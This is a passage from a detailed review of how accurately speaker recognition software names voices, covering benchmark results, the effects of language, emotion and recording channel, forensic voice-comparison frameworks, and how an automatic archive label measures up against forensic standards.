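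Two of the teams reported both error rates and costs. *The JHU-MIT System for NIST SRE24* (Villalba, Borgstrom and colleagues) describes the entry from Johns Hopkins University and MIT. *Analysis of the ABC classification backends for NIST SRE24* (Cumani, Silnova and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry from ABC, a group of European universities and a speech technology company. Each team entered one system trained only on data that NIST specified and another trained on any data it chose.

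| Team | Training data | Equal error rate | NIST's cost |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| JHU-MIT | Specified by NIST | 5.96% | 0.574 |
| ABC | Specified by NIST | 6.71% | 0.530 |
| JHU-MIT | Unrestricted | 3.60% | 0.366 |
| ABC | Unrestricted | 4.49% | 0.387 |

Other teams may have done better. NIST leaves team names out of its summary, and participants are not allowed to publicly compare themselves with another named team without that team's consent.

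NIST ranks systems by cost, which it calculates from the miss rate and the false match rate:

cost = miss rate + β × false match rate

The cost measure averages the result for β = 99 and β = 199, which weights a false match far more heavily than a miss. A system that ignored the audio and always answered "no" would have a cost of 1. A system that missed 22% of the people it was looking for and falsely accepted one stranger in 1,000 would have a cost of about 0.37. At the threshold where both error rates are 3.6%, the cost would be about 5.4, far worse than ignoring the audio. An equal error rate of 3.6% is therefore a poor guide to how well a system works when it has to avoid wrong names. Which team did better with NIST's data also depends on which measure is used.

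Poor calibration also raises the cost, because NIST fixes its thresholds in advance and applies them to the likelihood ratios that teams submit. For an equal error rate, researchers instead pick the threshold after they have seen the right answers, and the rates in Lin and colleagues' table benefit from the same hindsight.

Villalba and colleagues adapted their system to the new conditions using recordings of 20 speakers that resembled the test data. When they calibrated one model on the same 20 speakers, its detection cost in the evaluation was 1.04, slightly worse than ignoring the audio. The model had already adapted to those voices, so its scores on them were misleadingly good. When the team calibrated it on scores for speakers held out from the adaptation, the cost fell to 0.395. With ideal thresholds, both versions would have had a cost of about 0.38. An archive that tunes its software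 and sets its threshold on the same tapes could make the same mistake.

Differences between the sources of the recordings reduced accuracy the most. The JHU-MIT team's best system, which the team recalibrated after the evaluation, had a cost of 0.269 when both recordings were calls or both were videos, and 0.393 when one was a call and the other a video. Adding more video speech to the training data improved both figures but did not eliminate the difference. Language mattered less, with a cost of 0.311 for recordings in the same language and 0.350 for recordings in different ones. An archive that enrolls politicians from television and then searches radio phone-ins should therefore expect more errors than it would find in a test on television alone.

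The length of the enrollment samples had a smaller effect than NIST expected. Greenberg and colleagues report that some systems did better with three 10-second samples than with three 60-second samples. When Cumani and colleagues gave one classifier information about each recording's length, its equal error rate fell only from 5.09% to 4.97%. The length of the training clips mattered more. Barahona and colleagues lowered a model's equal error rate from 8.51% to 6.47% by using 40-second rather than 6-second clips in the last stage of training.

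Large combinations of models brought limited benefits. Greenberg and colleagues found that single models were competitive with combinations. Colibro, Vair and colleagues (2026) later built a two-model system that slightly outperformed their full entry with 69% less computation (*I4U's Official and Streamlined Audio Systems for NIST SRE24*).

Adding face recognition helped far more. In comparisons between a person's enrolled voice and a video, it reduced the JHU-MIT team's detection cost, a measure of error, from 0.415 with voice alone to 0.087. This is encouraging for television archives, but the task was to detect whether a person was in the video, and a face on screen does not show who is speaking a particular sentence.

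### Naming speakers in long meetings

VoxCeleb and VoxBlink2 supply short clips of one speaker each, but an archive first has to work out when each person speaks in a long recording. TST-Bench, which Lee and colleagues released in June 2026, tests this step, called diarization, together with naming. The researchers assembled 300 synthetic meetings of 20 to 60 minutes from audiobook recordings by 350 people and added background noise. They enrolled 150 of those people, using about 20 seconds of speech from each. The segments to be named average only 2.8 seconds.

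Lee and colleagues assumed that the software knew which enrolled people had attended each meeting. In October 2026 Heo and colleagues dropped this assumption, so the software had to choose among everyone enrolled. They also tested the software on real meetings in Korean with 53 enrolled speakers. The table gives the detection and identification rate at three false alarm rates.

| Meetings and candidates | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
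|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Synthetic, attendance known | 88.8% | 93.0% | 96.8% |
| Real, in English, attendance known | 94.5% | 94.7% | 98.9% |
| Synthetic, all 150 enrolled people | 82.2% | 87.9% | 92.2% |
| The same, with Heo and colleagues' correction | 87.1% | 91.1% | 93.8% |
| Real, in Korean, all 53 enrolled people | 80.0% | 81.6% | 87.7% |
| The same, with Heo and colleagues' correction | 81.8% | 85.3% | 88.5% |

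The two studies used different models, so the table doesn't isolate the value of an attendance list. The real English meetings had only three to eight speakers, which probably made them easier than the synthetic ones. The Korean results better indicate the risk for an archive without attendance records. At a 1% false alarm rate, the uncorrected software failed to name the right person in about 18% of the segments spoken by enrolled people.

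Even these figures leave out some of the speech that is hardest to attribute. Lee and colleagues scored only segments of at least one second in which nobody else was talking, so they would not have counted the second guest's interruptions in the radio interview. They also acknowledge that audiobook readers don't speak as people do in meetings, that an algorithm arranged the turns, and that the recordings lack the echo of a real room.

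One of their experiments compared two ways an archive could attach names. The software can name each segment separately, or it can choose one name for everything that diarization assigned to "Speaker A". At a 1% false alarm rate, using one name per speaker raised the share of correctly named segments on the synthetic meetings from 93.0% to 95.3%. But at 0.5%, it lowered the share from 88.8% to 81.8%, because a diarization error could put the wrong name on many segments at once. In the smaller real meetings, using one name per speaker caused no such drop.

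Heo and colleagues' correction uses the rest of the gallery to judge whether a match is believable. It starts with the score of the best match and subtracts two penalties:

corrected score = *s* − *ρ* − max(*r*² − *f*², 0) / (2*f*)

Here *s* is the best match's score after an earlier calibration step. The first penalty, *ρ*, measures the spread of the other enrolled people's scores, which tends to be wide when a shared recording channel has raised a stranger's scores. The second penalty compares the pattern of those other scores with the pattern that the matched person's own samples produce. The difference between the patterns is *r*, and *f* is the difference normal for that person's own recordings. The corrected score falls if a segment matches a person but resembles the other enrolled people in a way that person's samples never do.

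The correction slightly reduced accuracy with 10 people in the gallery, presumably because so few people provide little to compare. It added about 2 percentage points with 30 people and 3 to 4 points with 75 or 150. It also reduced the large differences between galleries. Who is in a gallery can evidently matter as much as its size, since before the correction the detection and identification rate ranged from 76.2% to 91.5% across random galleries of 75 people with the same software.

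### People who are hard to recognize

An average error rate can hide the fact that most speakers cause no errors. *Variability in performance across four generations of automatic speaker recognition systems* (Harrington, Hughes and colleagues, 2025) compares four types of software on the same mobile phone calls by 48 British men. The overall equal error rate was 44.5% for the oldest type, 23.5% for the second, 3.0% for the third and 7.0% for the newest. The researchers suspect that the newest type was at a disadvantage on telephone speech, which lacks the higher frequencies.

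The third and most accurate type of software could separate 38 of the 48 men perfectly from everyone else with a suitable threshold. Nine of the other ten had individual equal error rates below 3%, but the tenth man's was 27.9%. The men who were difficult for one type of software also tended to be difficult for the next. Buying a newer system may therefore reduce total errors without helping the people who suffer most of them.

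Harrington and colleagues then looked for the cause and found that eight of the ten men had one recording that matched poorly with their other two, which matched each other well. The problem recordings differed in background noise, voice quality or vocal effort, such as more forceful speech. For these men, the difficulty may come from a particular phone call, and a different sample might solve it. For each of the other two men, almost all the troublesome comparisons were with a single other person, including eight out of nine in one case. A better sample may not help someone whose voice resembles another person's, and this kind of error puts the wrong name in a transcript.

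The study had only three to seven recordings per man, too few to reliably distinguish a difficult voice from a few unlucky recordings. There is also no obvious way to identify difficult speakers in advance. *Exploring individual speaker characteristics within a forensic automatic speaker recognition system* (2024) found that neither pitch nor voice quality was a good guide to which speakers would cause errors.

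### Changes of language

Many public figures give interviews in more than one language. The 2026 TidyVoice challenge used recordings of volunteers reading aloud to test whether software could still recognize people when they switched languages. The organizers provided a baseline system trained on VoxBlink2, VoxCeleb and part of their own data. *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) gives that system's equal error rate for four kinds of comparison.

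| Recordings of the same person | Recordings of different people | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Same language | Different languages | 0.88% |
| Different languages | Different languages | 1.79% |
| Same language | Same language | 2.97% |
| Different languages | Same language | 5.19% |

The software treats language as part of a person's voice. This improves accuracy when each person sticks to one language and strangers speak another, but reduces it when people switch languages and strangers speak the one they were enrolled in. Suppose the archive enrolls X from speeches in English. If X then gives an interview in French, the software may miss her, while an unknown guest speaking English is slightly more likely to be identified as her.

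Languages that were absent from the training data caused more errors. The final test used 2,200 speakers and 38 new languages. The baseline's equal error rate was about 9.1% when people's enrollment samples were in familiar languages and the test recordings were in new ones, and about 11.6% when both were in new languages. The official results from TidyVoice 2026 Challenge (2026) show that much of this error was avoidable, since the best of the 42 teams reached 1.39% and 1.95% on the two tests. Twelve teams did worse than the baseline on the first test, and the worst had an equal error rate of 21.4%.

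A low error rate on development recordings does not guarantee similar accuracy in the final test. For one entry, described in *Simple Language Normalization Wins*, Hosseini-Kivanani (2026) estimated which parts of an embedding changed when the same person switched languages, and removed them. This lowered the equal error rate on the development recordings from 2.70% to 2.18%. In the final test, which used new languages, the equal error rate was 8.40% with the correction and 8.92% without it. The correction still helped, but the improvement was small compared with the increase in errors between the development recordings and the final test.

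The JHU-MIT team found a much smaller effect of language on NIST's recordings, but these involved only three languages, and the team had adapted its system to all of them. Results for an archive with recordings in a less common language will probably be closer to TidyVoice's. English accounts for about 23% of TidyVoice's development recordings, while Hausa, Yoruba and Upper Sorbian have fewer than 100 recordings each, so a system could fail on nearly every Yoruba speaker and still have a good overall score.

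### Emotion and deliberate changes of voice

A politician may sound quite different in a studio interview and at a rally. *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of emotion using a collection of acted speech. The average equal error rate of 12 models was 8.3% when both recordings were emotionally neutral, and 25.6% when the enrollment sample was neutral and the test recording was fearful. It was 19.1% when both were fearful, so the mismatch explains only part of the increase. Five of the models were general speech models not trained to tell speakers apart, which inflates all these averages. An archive's software would probably have lower error rates, but a calm studio sample is still a risky basis for recognizing someone who is shouting or frightened.

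Deliberate changes have an even larger effect. In *Speech After Gender* (2024), two widely available models had equal error rates of 0.80% and 0.92% on VoxCeleb, but 29.0% and 21.5% on recordings of people who intentionally altered their voices. The models did about as well on another collection of ordinary speech as on VoxCeleb, so unfamiliar recordings alone don't explain the difference. Software also misnamed Japanese voice actors roughly two to six times as often as ordinary volunteers, according to *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution* (2026).

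When a person's voice varies, the most direct result is that the software fails to name them, because the new recording no longer resembles the old sample. Variation can also lead to wrong names. If the software keeps missing a comedian's impressions, an archivist may lower the match threshold to catch them, which makes the software more likely to mistake any stranger in the archive for an enrolled person.

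### Sex, age and accent

Researchers have called for separate results by group for some years, and Kamel and colleagues cite Hutiri and Ding's 2022 work on speaker recognition as one reason for examining gaps between groups. Studies usually report separate equal error rates for groups such as women and men. These can be misleading because each rate uses a different threshold, while an archive normally applies the same threshold to everyone.

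The JHU-MIT results show that similar equal error rates for men and women can hide a difference that people would experience in practice. With NIST's training data, the team's recalibrated system had an equal error rate of 5.60% for both groups, but at the thresholds NIST had fixed in advance, the cost was 0.588 for men and 0.495 for women. With unrestricted training data, men had a slightly lower equal error rate than women, 3.31% against 3.44%, but still had a higher cost, 0.341 against 0.320. The team attributes part of the difference to poorer calibration for men. These results come from one team and one group of speakers, so they don't show that men generally fare worse.

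The evidence on accent is harder to interpret. Kamel and colleagues' accented speakers come from a different collection than the speakers they would be compared with, so differences in recording conditions could be mistaken for the effect of accent. The researchers therefore draw no conclusions about accent from that comparison.

Their data on age are also limited because they compare one age group with speakers of all ages and don't measure how one person's voice changes over time. An archive may need to recognize a minister in a 1975 recording from a sample recorded in 2005. A test that compares young people with old people, each recorded over a short period, can't show how often the software would succeed at this.

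### From a benchmark to an archive

One way to estimate an archive's error rate is to start with a good benchmark result and add an increase for each difficulty, such as noise, emotion or the telephone. Kamel and colleagues tested this approach by measuring how much each of two conditions raised the equal error rate, adding the increases together, and comparing the prediction with the actual rate when both conditions were present. For models built to recognize speakers, the predictions for emotion and noise were off by less than one percentage point on average, but in individual settings the actual rate ranged from 5.9 points below the prediction to 13.9 points above it. The researchers also warn that they could not confirm that all the comparisons used properly matched recordings, so even the small average error may not be reliable.

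An old radio interview may combine a worn tape, a telephone line, an excited guest and a 30-year gap between samples. No benchmark described here includes that combination, and adding up the results for each condition will not reliably predict how the software would perform on it. Researchers can measure how many speakers the software names at a 1% false alarm rate because they know who is speaking in the benchmark recordings and can find the threshold that produces that rate. The same threshold may produce a very different false alarm rate on the archive's tapes.

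The archive can measure its error rate only on recordings whose speakers it already knows. Those are likely to be the best-documented tapes, with famous guests, clear sound and a complete programme log. The tapes that most need automatic naming lack such records, and the software may do considerably worse on them.

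## How forensic scientists test and report voice comparisons

In forensic voice comparison, scientists examine recordings to help a court decide whether they contain the same speaker. Researchers have called for realistic tests of the methods since the 1960s. Such tests are needed because a method can reach court before anyone knows how often it is wrong, as one early method did in the United States.

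### Voiceprints

The method relied on the sound spectrograph, a Bell Telephone Laboratories machine that printed a picture of the energy in speech at each frequency over time. *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of identifying people from these pictures to a secret wartime project. In 1944 two Bell researchers, C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp, warned that emotion, microphones and disguise all change how a person's speech looks on paper. They also proposed measuring how common each feature of speech was, since sharing a common feature proves little. Their report stayed classified until 1960, and no surviving record shows a successful test of the procedure.

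Lawrence Kersta, also of Bell, promoted a much simpler procedure in 1962. An examiner placed spectrograms of the same ten common words side by side and judged mainly by eye whether they matched. Kersta reported that 99.65% of identifications were correct, but the true speaker was always among the candidates in his tests. Some courts had admitted this evidence by the early 1970s. Others refused it, and one appeals court recorded in 1968 that Kersta had admitted his process was an art and his opinion entirely subjective.

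A large study at Michigan State University, which trained 29 examiners and had them make 34,996 visual comparisons, produced less impressive results. In conditions meant to resemble casework, examiners who had to reach a decision had a false identification rate of about 6% and a false elimination rate of about 13%. The researchers estimated that letting examiners decline when unsure would have cut these rates to about 2% and 5%, but examiners would have decided only 74% of comparisons. FBI examiners later reported rates of 0.31% and 0.53% in a survey of 2,000 comparisons, but they had decided only 34.8% of them. Declining to answer reduces errors, as a high threshold does in software, so an error rate is hard to interpret without the share of cases left undecided.

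In 1976 the FBI asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the method. Eight experts wrote the National Research Council's *On the Theory and Practice of Voice Identification* (1979), which Koenig, an FBI agent, summarized for police. The committee found that a spoken word, unlike a fingerprint, looks at least slightly different each time a person says it. Accuracy varied widely with the voices, recordings, equipment and examiner, and researchers had measured it for only a few of the combinations that occur in real cases. The committee urged great caution but took no position on using the method in court. It also pointed out that scientists can measure an error rate, but deciding whether that rate is acceptable in a particular case requires a value judgment.

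Voiceprinting, the comparison of voices by spectrogram, declined slowly. In an INTERPOL survey published in 2016, 44 police agencies said they could compare voices. Morrison and Enzinger report that 21 of them still used spectrograms, alone or with listening. In 2024 a subcommittee of OSAC, a US organization that develops forensic standards, said the wider field had rejected the belief that voiceprinting is scientifically valid. The word is still used, for example by pyannoteAI, whose "voiceprints" are not spectrograms. Yang and colleagues object that the term still suggests a fixed and unique mark.

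### Four ways to state a conclusion

Suppose an anonymous man phones a contractor and offers him the dam contract for cash. The contractor records the call, and police later record an interview with X, the former minister. An examiner compares the two recordings and finds a likelihood ratio of 200. The table shows how the examiner might report this result under four frameworks that Morrison and Enzinger describe.

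| Framework | Conclusion | What it asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Identification, exclusion or inconclusive | "The caller is X." | X certainly made the call |
| Posterior probability | "There is a 95% probability that the caller is X." | How likely X is to be the caller, given the voices and a prior probability |
| UK position statement | "The voices are consistent, and what they share is highly distinctive." | X could be the caller, and few other men would fit |
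| Likelihood ratio | "The evidence is 200 times more probable if X called than if another man from the relevant population did." | How strong the voice evidence is |

An examiner who reports an identification claims to be certain that X made the call. If the examiner is certain, then logically no other evidence can matter, even an airline record that puts X on a plane at the time. In 2016 President Obama's science advisers said courts should not let forensic examiners claim 100% certainty.

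A posterior probability allows for doubt but depends on the prior odds as well as the voices. An examiner who reports 95% from a likelihood ratio of 200 must have started with prior odds of about 1 to 10. If the examiner chose those odds after learning that the call came from X's office, the court might count the office evidence twice.

British practitioners and researchers published the UK position statement in 2007. Under it, an examiner first decided whether the voices were consistent with a single speaker, and then rated how distinctive they were on a five-level scale from "not distinctive" to "exceptionally distinctive". These steps resemble the two parts of a likelihood ratio, similarity and typicality, but the examiner judged them on different scales. A court had no correct way to combine a rating of "highly distinctive" with other evidence, such as an airline record. Its lead authors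 abandoned the statement in 2015 and now express likelihood ratios in words.

A likelihood ratio leaves the prior odds to the court. Expressing the ratio in words adds some ambiguity, because people differ on what "much more probable" means. A 2015 European guideline reduces this ambiguity by assigning each phrase a range of numbers.

Practice has varied widely. In a 2011 survey of 35 practitioners, 14 used posterior probabilities, 11 used the UK framework and seven used likelihood ratios. Of the 44 police agencies in the INTERPOL survey, 22 used identification or exclusion, a framework that doesn't allow for uncertainty, and 18 used likelihood ratios. The two surveys reached different groups, so they don't show a trend.

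### The 2021 consensus

The reliability of a likelihood ratio depends on the system that produced it. *Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) sets out how an examiner can decide whether a system is good enough for a particular case. The document has 13 authors and seven supporters, including staff of government laboratories in Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. It is a set of recommendations, not a formal standard, and covers systems that use measurements and statistical models to produce numeric likelihood ratios.

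In the dam case, the examiner would first state two mutually exclusive hypotheses: X made the call, or another man from the relevant population did. The examiner should tell the court which population this is, since the ratio depends on it.

The examiner then needs recordings of many other people from that population. In each test pair, one recording should resemble the anonymous call and the other should resemble the police interview in speaking style, noise, length, telephone line and file compression. The time between the two recordings should also be similar to that in the case. The examiner must judge subjectively whether the resemblance is close enough, and should tell the court so and explain the judgment. Morrison and colleagues accept this subjectivity because a judgment made before anyone compares the voices in the case leaves less room for bias than a judgment about the voices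 themselves. An examiner can reuse an earlier test if its conditions were similar. If no suitable recordings exist and the examiner can't make any, the examiner should stop.

The examiner next calibrates the system with recordings that meet the same requirements, then tests it on different speakers. Testing on the same speakers gives misleadingly good results, as the JHU-MIT team found in NIST's evaluation. If speakers are scarce, the examiner can use cross-validation. For each pair of test recordings, this means calibrating the system on everyone except the one or two speakers in the pair, then scoring the pair.

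The examiner reports the results as a Cllr value and a graph called a Tippett plot, and stops if either shows that the system is badly calibrated. A Cllr above 1 clearly indicates bad calibration, though a lower value doesn't rule it out. For a well-calibrated system, Morrison and colleagues argue that 1 is the only logical pass mark, because any such system with a Cllr below 1 provides some useful information. Weak evidence can add up, since three independent pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 5 give a combined ratio of 125.

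This pass mark suits a court that will hear other evidence, but it would be far too lenient for an archive that names speakers from their voices alone. A system with a Cllr of 0.95 would pass, even though it gives almost no information about most recordings.

### How to read a Tippett plot

A Tippett plot shows every result in a test, whereas Cllr summarizes them in one number. The plot's horizontal axis gives the likelihood ratio in powers of ten, and its vertical axis gives the share of test pairs. The curve that rises to the right shows the share of same-speaker pairs with a ratio at or below each value. The curve that rises to the left shows the share of different-speaker pairs with a ratio at or above each value. The table gives points from the plot of an invented test with 50 same-speaker pairs and 200 different-speaker pairs.

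| Likelihood ratio | Same-speaker pairs at or below it | Different-speaker pairs at or above it |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1/100 | 0% | 60% |
| 1/10 | 2% | 25% |
| 1 | 8% | 6% |
| 10 | 30% | 1% |
| 100 | 70% | 0% |

The middle row shows how often the ratio failed to support the correct answer. The system gave 8% of same-speaker pairs a ratio of 1 or less, and 6% of different-speaker pairs a ratio of 1 or more. The row for 10 shows that different-speaker pairs rarely received a ratio that high, as only two of the 200 did.

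The two curves cross near a ratio of 1, at a height of about 7%, which is the equal error rate. A better system's curves would cross lower and slope more gently, because more of its ratios would be far from 1. Poor calibration would also be visible in the plot. If every ratio were ten times too high, both curves would shift right and cross near 10. If the ratios were all too close to 1, the curves would be too steep.

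The examiner also uses the plot to check the result in the case. If the ratios in the test ran from 1/1,000 to 100, a ratio of 10,000 for X would be suspicious. Morrison and colleagues suggest the likely cause would be a mistake, such as using test recordings that don't match the conditions of the case.

### Ten systems tested on one case

Between 2016 and 2019, laboratories tested ten systems on recordings that imitated a single real case. The questioned recording was a landline call to a call center, and the known recording was a police interview. Morrison and Enzinger (2016) launched the project, forensic_eval_01, in *Multi-laboratory evaluation of forensic voice comparison systems*, as laboratories came under growing pressure to validate their methods.

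*Validation of an ECAPA-TDNN system for Forensic Automatic Speaker Recognition* (Sigona and Grimaldi, 2023) describes the data used to test a speaker recognition system. The test's organizers took high-quality recordings and added the effects of a telephone line and office noise to the calls, and echo and ventilation noise to the interviews. They supplied recordings of 105 speakers for training and 61 for testing. Each test call lasted 46 seconds and each interview about 126 seconds. The test consisted of 111 same-speaker and 9,720 different-speaker comparisons.

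Morrison and Enzinger's (2019) conclusion, published under the same title as their introduction, gives the results for the best version of each system.

| System | Technology | Cllr | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Batvox 3.1 | Older statistical model | 0.593 | 12.6% |
| Microsoft toolbox | Older statistical model | 0.576 | 13.9% |
| Microsoft toolbox | i-vector | 0.449 | 8.5% |
| Batvox 4.1 | i-vector | 0.365 | 9.6% |
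| Phonexia XL3 | i-vector and neural network | 0.294 | 6.6% |
| Nuance 9.2 | i-vector | 0.285 | 4.7% |
| VOCALISE 2017B | i-vector | 0.267 | 7.0% |
| Nuance 11.1 | i-vector and neural network | 0.255 | 3.1% |
| VOCALISE 2019A | Neural network embedding | 0.246 | 5.3% |
| Phonexia BETA4 | Neural network embedding | 0.208 | 2.2% |

Systems built on newer technology generally did better, as did those the laboratories had adapted to the conditions of the case. Using more recordings from those conditions improved results further. The figures somewhat overstate how well the systems perform, because the table uses the version of each system that did best, or nearly best, on the test itself.

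Ideal calibration would have cut Cllr by more than half for both Phonexia BETA4 (from 0.208 to 0.098) and Nuance 11.1 (from 0.255 to 0.124). Nuance 11.1's poor calibration explains why its Cllr was worse than VOCALISE 2019A's, even though its equal error rate was lower.

Sigona and Grimaldi later used the same data to test four versions of a system built on one freely available neural network. The versions differed in how they used the training recordings. The version that did not use them had a Cllr of 0.258. The best version adjusted each embedding using the 100 training recordings most similar to it, which reduced Cllr to 0.089.

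That version was also the least consistent. When Sigona and Grimaldi compared the same call with different interviews of one person, the 95% range of the likelihood ratios extended about 340-fold in either direction, compared with about sixfold for Phonexia BETA4. A reported ratio of 1,000 might have been 3 or 340,000 if the police had interviewed the suspect on another day. Some of the spread may come from extreme ratios, where a large difference hardly changes the conclusion. Still, a court that sees only the Cllr would not know how much the ratio depends on the choice of interview.

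Morrison and Enzinger warn that the ranking may not hold in other cases, and Harrington and colleagues found that newer software did worse than its predecessor on the British phone calls they tested.

*Validations of an alpha version of the E3 Forensic Speech Science System* (Weber, Enzinger and colleagues, 2022) shows what a test for a specific case involves. The system had matched the best earlier Cllr of 0.208 on the forensic_eval_01 data, but the new case involved women speaking Australian English, with questioned recordings of several lengths. The researchers recreated those conditions and tested the system on men first, so they could fix any problems without using up the women's recordings. The system did well on the men, so they left it unchanged and ran the final test on the women.

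### Why examiners cap the ratio

Calibration software can produce a likelihood ratio of a billion from a test on a few dozen people. It converts scores into ratios with a straight line that has no upper limit, so an unusually high score gives an enormous ratio. The problem is worst when a small test happens to separate the same-speaker and different-speaker pairs perfectly. Ordinary logistic regression then has no best slope, because a steeper line always fits better, and the ratios grow without limit as the line steepens.

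The number of different-speaker pairs in a test limits how large a likelihood ratio the test can support. Suppose every same-speaker pair scores above some value and none of *N* independent different-speaker pairs does. With 95% confidence, the true share of different-speaker pairs above that value is less than about 3/*N*. The test therefore supports a likelihood ratio of about *N*/3 for a score above that value.

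If each of the 61 test speakers in forensic_eval_01 appears only once, they form 30 pairs, which would support a likelihood ratio of about 10. Pairing each man's call with every other man's interview gives 3,660 combinations, which would support a ratio of about 1,200 if they were all independent. They aren't independent because each man appears in many of them, so the supportable ratio lies somewhere between these two figures.

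An examiner can cap the reported ratio at a value the test supports, but the report then understates some evidence that is stronger than the cap. The 2021 consensus doesn't prescribe a cap, and it allows a ratio slightly beyond the range seen in the test. Weber and colleagues instead added an adjustment to the calibration, with the weight of one imaginary speaker, that makes the system less likely to overstate the evidence in either direction.

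### The dispute over human judgment

Many examiners work mainly by ear. They listen for pronunciation, intonation and voice quality, measure features such as pitch, and judge what the similarities and differences mean. In the 2011 survey, 25 of the 35 practitioners combined listening and measurement. Other laboratories also use automatic comparison software. *Same Speaker, Not Human* (2026) describes Czech casework in which the examiner weighs listening, acoustic measurements and an automatic score or likelihood ratio together.

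Morrison and colleagues want examiners to report the output of a validated statistical system directly, without adjusting it by ear. They argue that this makes the result easier to reproduce and less open to bias. They also cite studies in which methods based on acoustic measurements performed much worse than automatic systems, and point out that human analysis is expensive to test because it requires skilled labor.

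In 2023, Kirchhübel, Brown and Foulkes proposed a way to validate human analysis and illustrated it with one examiner's comparison of a single pair of recordings. Morrison replied that a single pair cannot validate a method, and suggested that a practical test might include between the high tens and low hundreds of speakers. In *Realistic solutions for practising forensic scientists*, Kirchhübel and colleagues answered that the pair was only one part of a portfolio. Examiners would complete many exercises throughout their careers, with different accents, recording types and lengths, and outside experts would review the work.

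One possible exercise is blind grouping, in which a colleague cuts up recordings of the known speaker, the questioned speaker and several similar-sounding people. The examiner then sorts the unlabeled pieces by speaker without knowing how many speakers there are. Mistakes in sorting the similar-sounding people show how reliable the examiner is on that kind of material.

Kirchhübel and colleagues believe human analysis cannot be tested on the scale Morrison wants. One comparison takes at least 10 hours, so 100 same-speaker and 100 different-speaker comparisons would take at least 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks. The examiner would have to repeat the test for a case with a different kind of recording or speaker. They add that many recordings are too poor for automatic systems, so banning human analysis would leave many cases with no analysis at all. They favor using both methods together.

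Practitioners who rely on human analysis are right that the 2021 consensus doesn't cover their method. It is limited to systems that produce numeric likelihood ratios from data and statistical models, and Morrison's suggestion that minor changes of wording could extend it goes beyond what the group agreed. But falling outside the scope of the consensus doesn't show that human analysis is reliable.

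The argument that testing takes too much work is stronger, but it only explains why error rates are missing. An examiner who completes 30 exercises without a mistake has shown, with 95% confidence, only that their error rate on such exercises is below about 10%. Laboratories could share a larger test. Twenty examiners working 100 hours each could complete 200 comparisons between them, although the result would describe the group better than any one member.

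Poor recordings are a problem for both sides. Human examiners may be the only ones who can analyze them, but errors are also most likely on these recordings, so human accuracy most needs testing there. Morrison's approach would also leave some cases unanswered, because under the consensus examiners should stop if they can't find suitable test data.

The two sides also disagree about whether examiners should state their conclusions as numbers. Kirchhübel and colleagues say their examiners followed the logic of the likelihood ratio but expressed it in words, partly because a 2009 English appeal ruling opposes numerical estimates not based on data. Morrison cites a European guideline that calls for numerical probabilities even when they come from expert knowledge. Numbers would let testers calculate a Cllr for human examiners, but in court they could make an educated guess look like a measurement.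 Examiners could avoid both problems by giving numbers in tests and words in court.

### What the standards require

ISO 21043 is an international standard for forensic science as a whole. Its five parts cover vocabulary, the handling of items, analysis, interpretation and reporting. For analysis, ISO (2025) requires suitable methods, proper controls and qualified staff. The part on interpretation, published in June 2025, applies to opinions based on either human judgment or statistical models, so it doesn't exclude either side of the dispute (ISO, 2025). For reporting, ISO (2025) aims for reports that are accurate, transparent, complete, unambiguous and impartial.

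ISO 21043 is a standard written for every forensic discipline. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues interpret it from the viewpoint that examiners should use likelihood ratios and validate their methods in casework conditions.

The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes (ENFSI) has guidelines from 2015 for automatic and semiautomatic speaker recognition. They call for likelihood ratios, transparent methods, protection against bias, and tests in conditions like those of the case. *Same Speaker, Not Human* still cites them in November 2026 as the specification for this framework, but notes that the voice comparison guidelines it cites define no comparable procedure for deciding whether speech is synthetic. The examiner's routine had no dedicated test for this either, so a laboratory could follow its usual procedure carefully and still mistake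 a cloned voice for the person's own.

In England and Wales, the Forensic Science Regulator's codes already required validated methods in 2020, and a statutory code replaced those codes in October 2023. Under the regulator's 2021 guidance on expert opinions, experts may give numerical values only when suitable data support them. Otherwise, they should express the strength of the evidence in words. This supports Kirchhübel and colleagues' view of how to report an opinion, although the regulator acknowledges in the same guidance that a ratio based on experience is harder to test than one based on data and statistical models.

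In the United States, OSAC's speaker recognition subcommittee was still developing standards in 2020. In its 2024 guide to the field, the subcommittee rejects voiceprinting.

### How an automatic label compares

These documents are meant for forensic work, not for archives that label old broadcasts. But a reader who sees the name X beside the radio interview has to judge, as a court would, whether X is the speaker, and the label meets few of the requirements these documents set for forensic comparisons.

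The label does best on consistency, because the same software with the same settings should give the same score every time, and rumors about X and the dam don't influence it. However, a name with no qualification is in effect an identification, which leaves no room for doubt. The label comes with no alternative hypothesis, and the 20 politicians in the gallery are not the relevant population, because the guest might not be any of them. The score of 0.62 is not a likelihood ratio, and nobody has calibrated it on recordings like this one. The website also gives no Cllr or Tippett plot from a test on similar recordings.

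A forensic examiner who followed the 2021 consensus would decline to compare the voices if they could not find suitable test recordings, but the archive's software compares them and prints a name even when no such recordings are available.

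## Whether human listeners can catch the errors

Companies and archives often rely on a person to check the software's work. An archive might check only the names with low scores, as pyannoteAI suggests, or ask staff to check every name against the audio before publishing it. These checks help only if listeners reject wrong names more often than right ones.

In the earlier example of an archive where enrolled people speak 1% of the segments, the software produced 8,700 right names and 9,900 wrong ones. Suppose a reviewer approves 90% of the right names and 30% of the wrong ones. The archive would then publish 7,830 right names and 2,970 wrong ones, raising the share of right names from 47% to 72.5%. But the software tends to confuse people who sound alike, so the wrong names may seem plausible to the reviewer too. If the reviewer approves 80% of them instead of 30%, the share of right names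 rises only to about 50%.

### Listeners compared with a forensic system

In 2013 a US federal court refused to hear a voice comparison expert because it considered the jury "perfectly well-equipped" to compare the voices itself. Basu, Bali and colleagues (2022), in *Speaker identification in courtroom contexts*, tested how well individuals make such comparisons. They recruited 169 people with university degrees to stand in for judges. Each heard 61 pairs of 15-second recordings from forensic_eval_01, the simulated case with a noisy phone call and a police interview, and gave a likelihood ratio for each pair.

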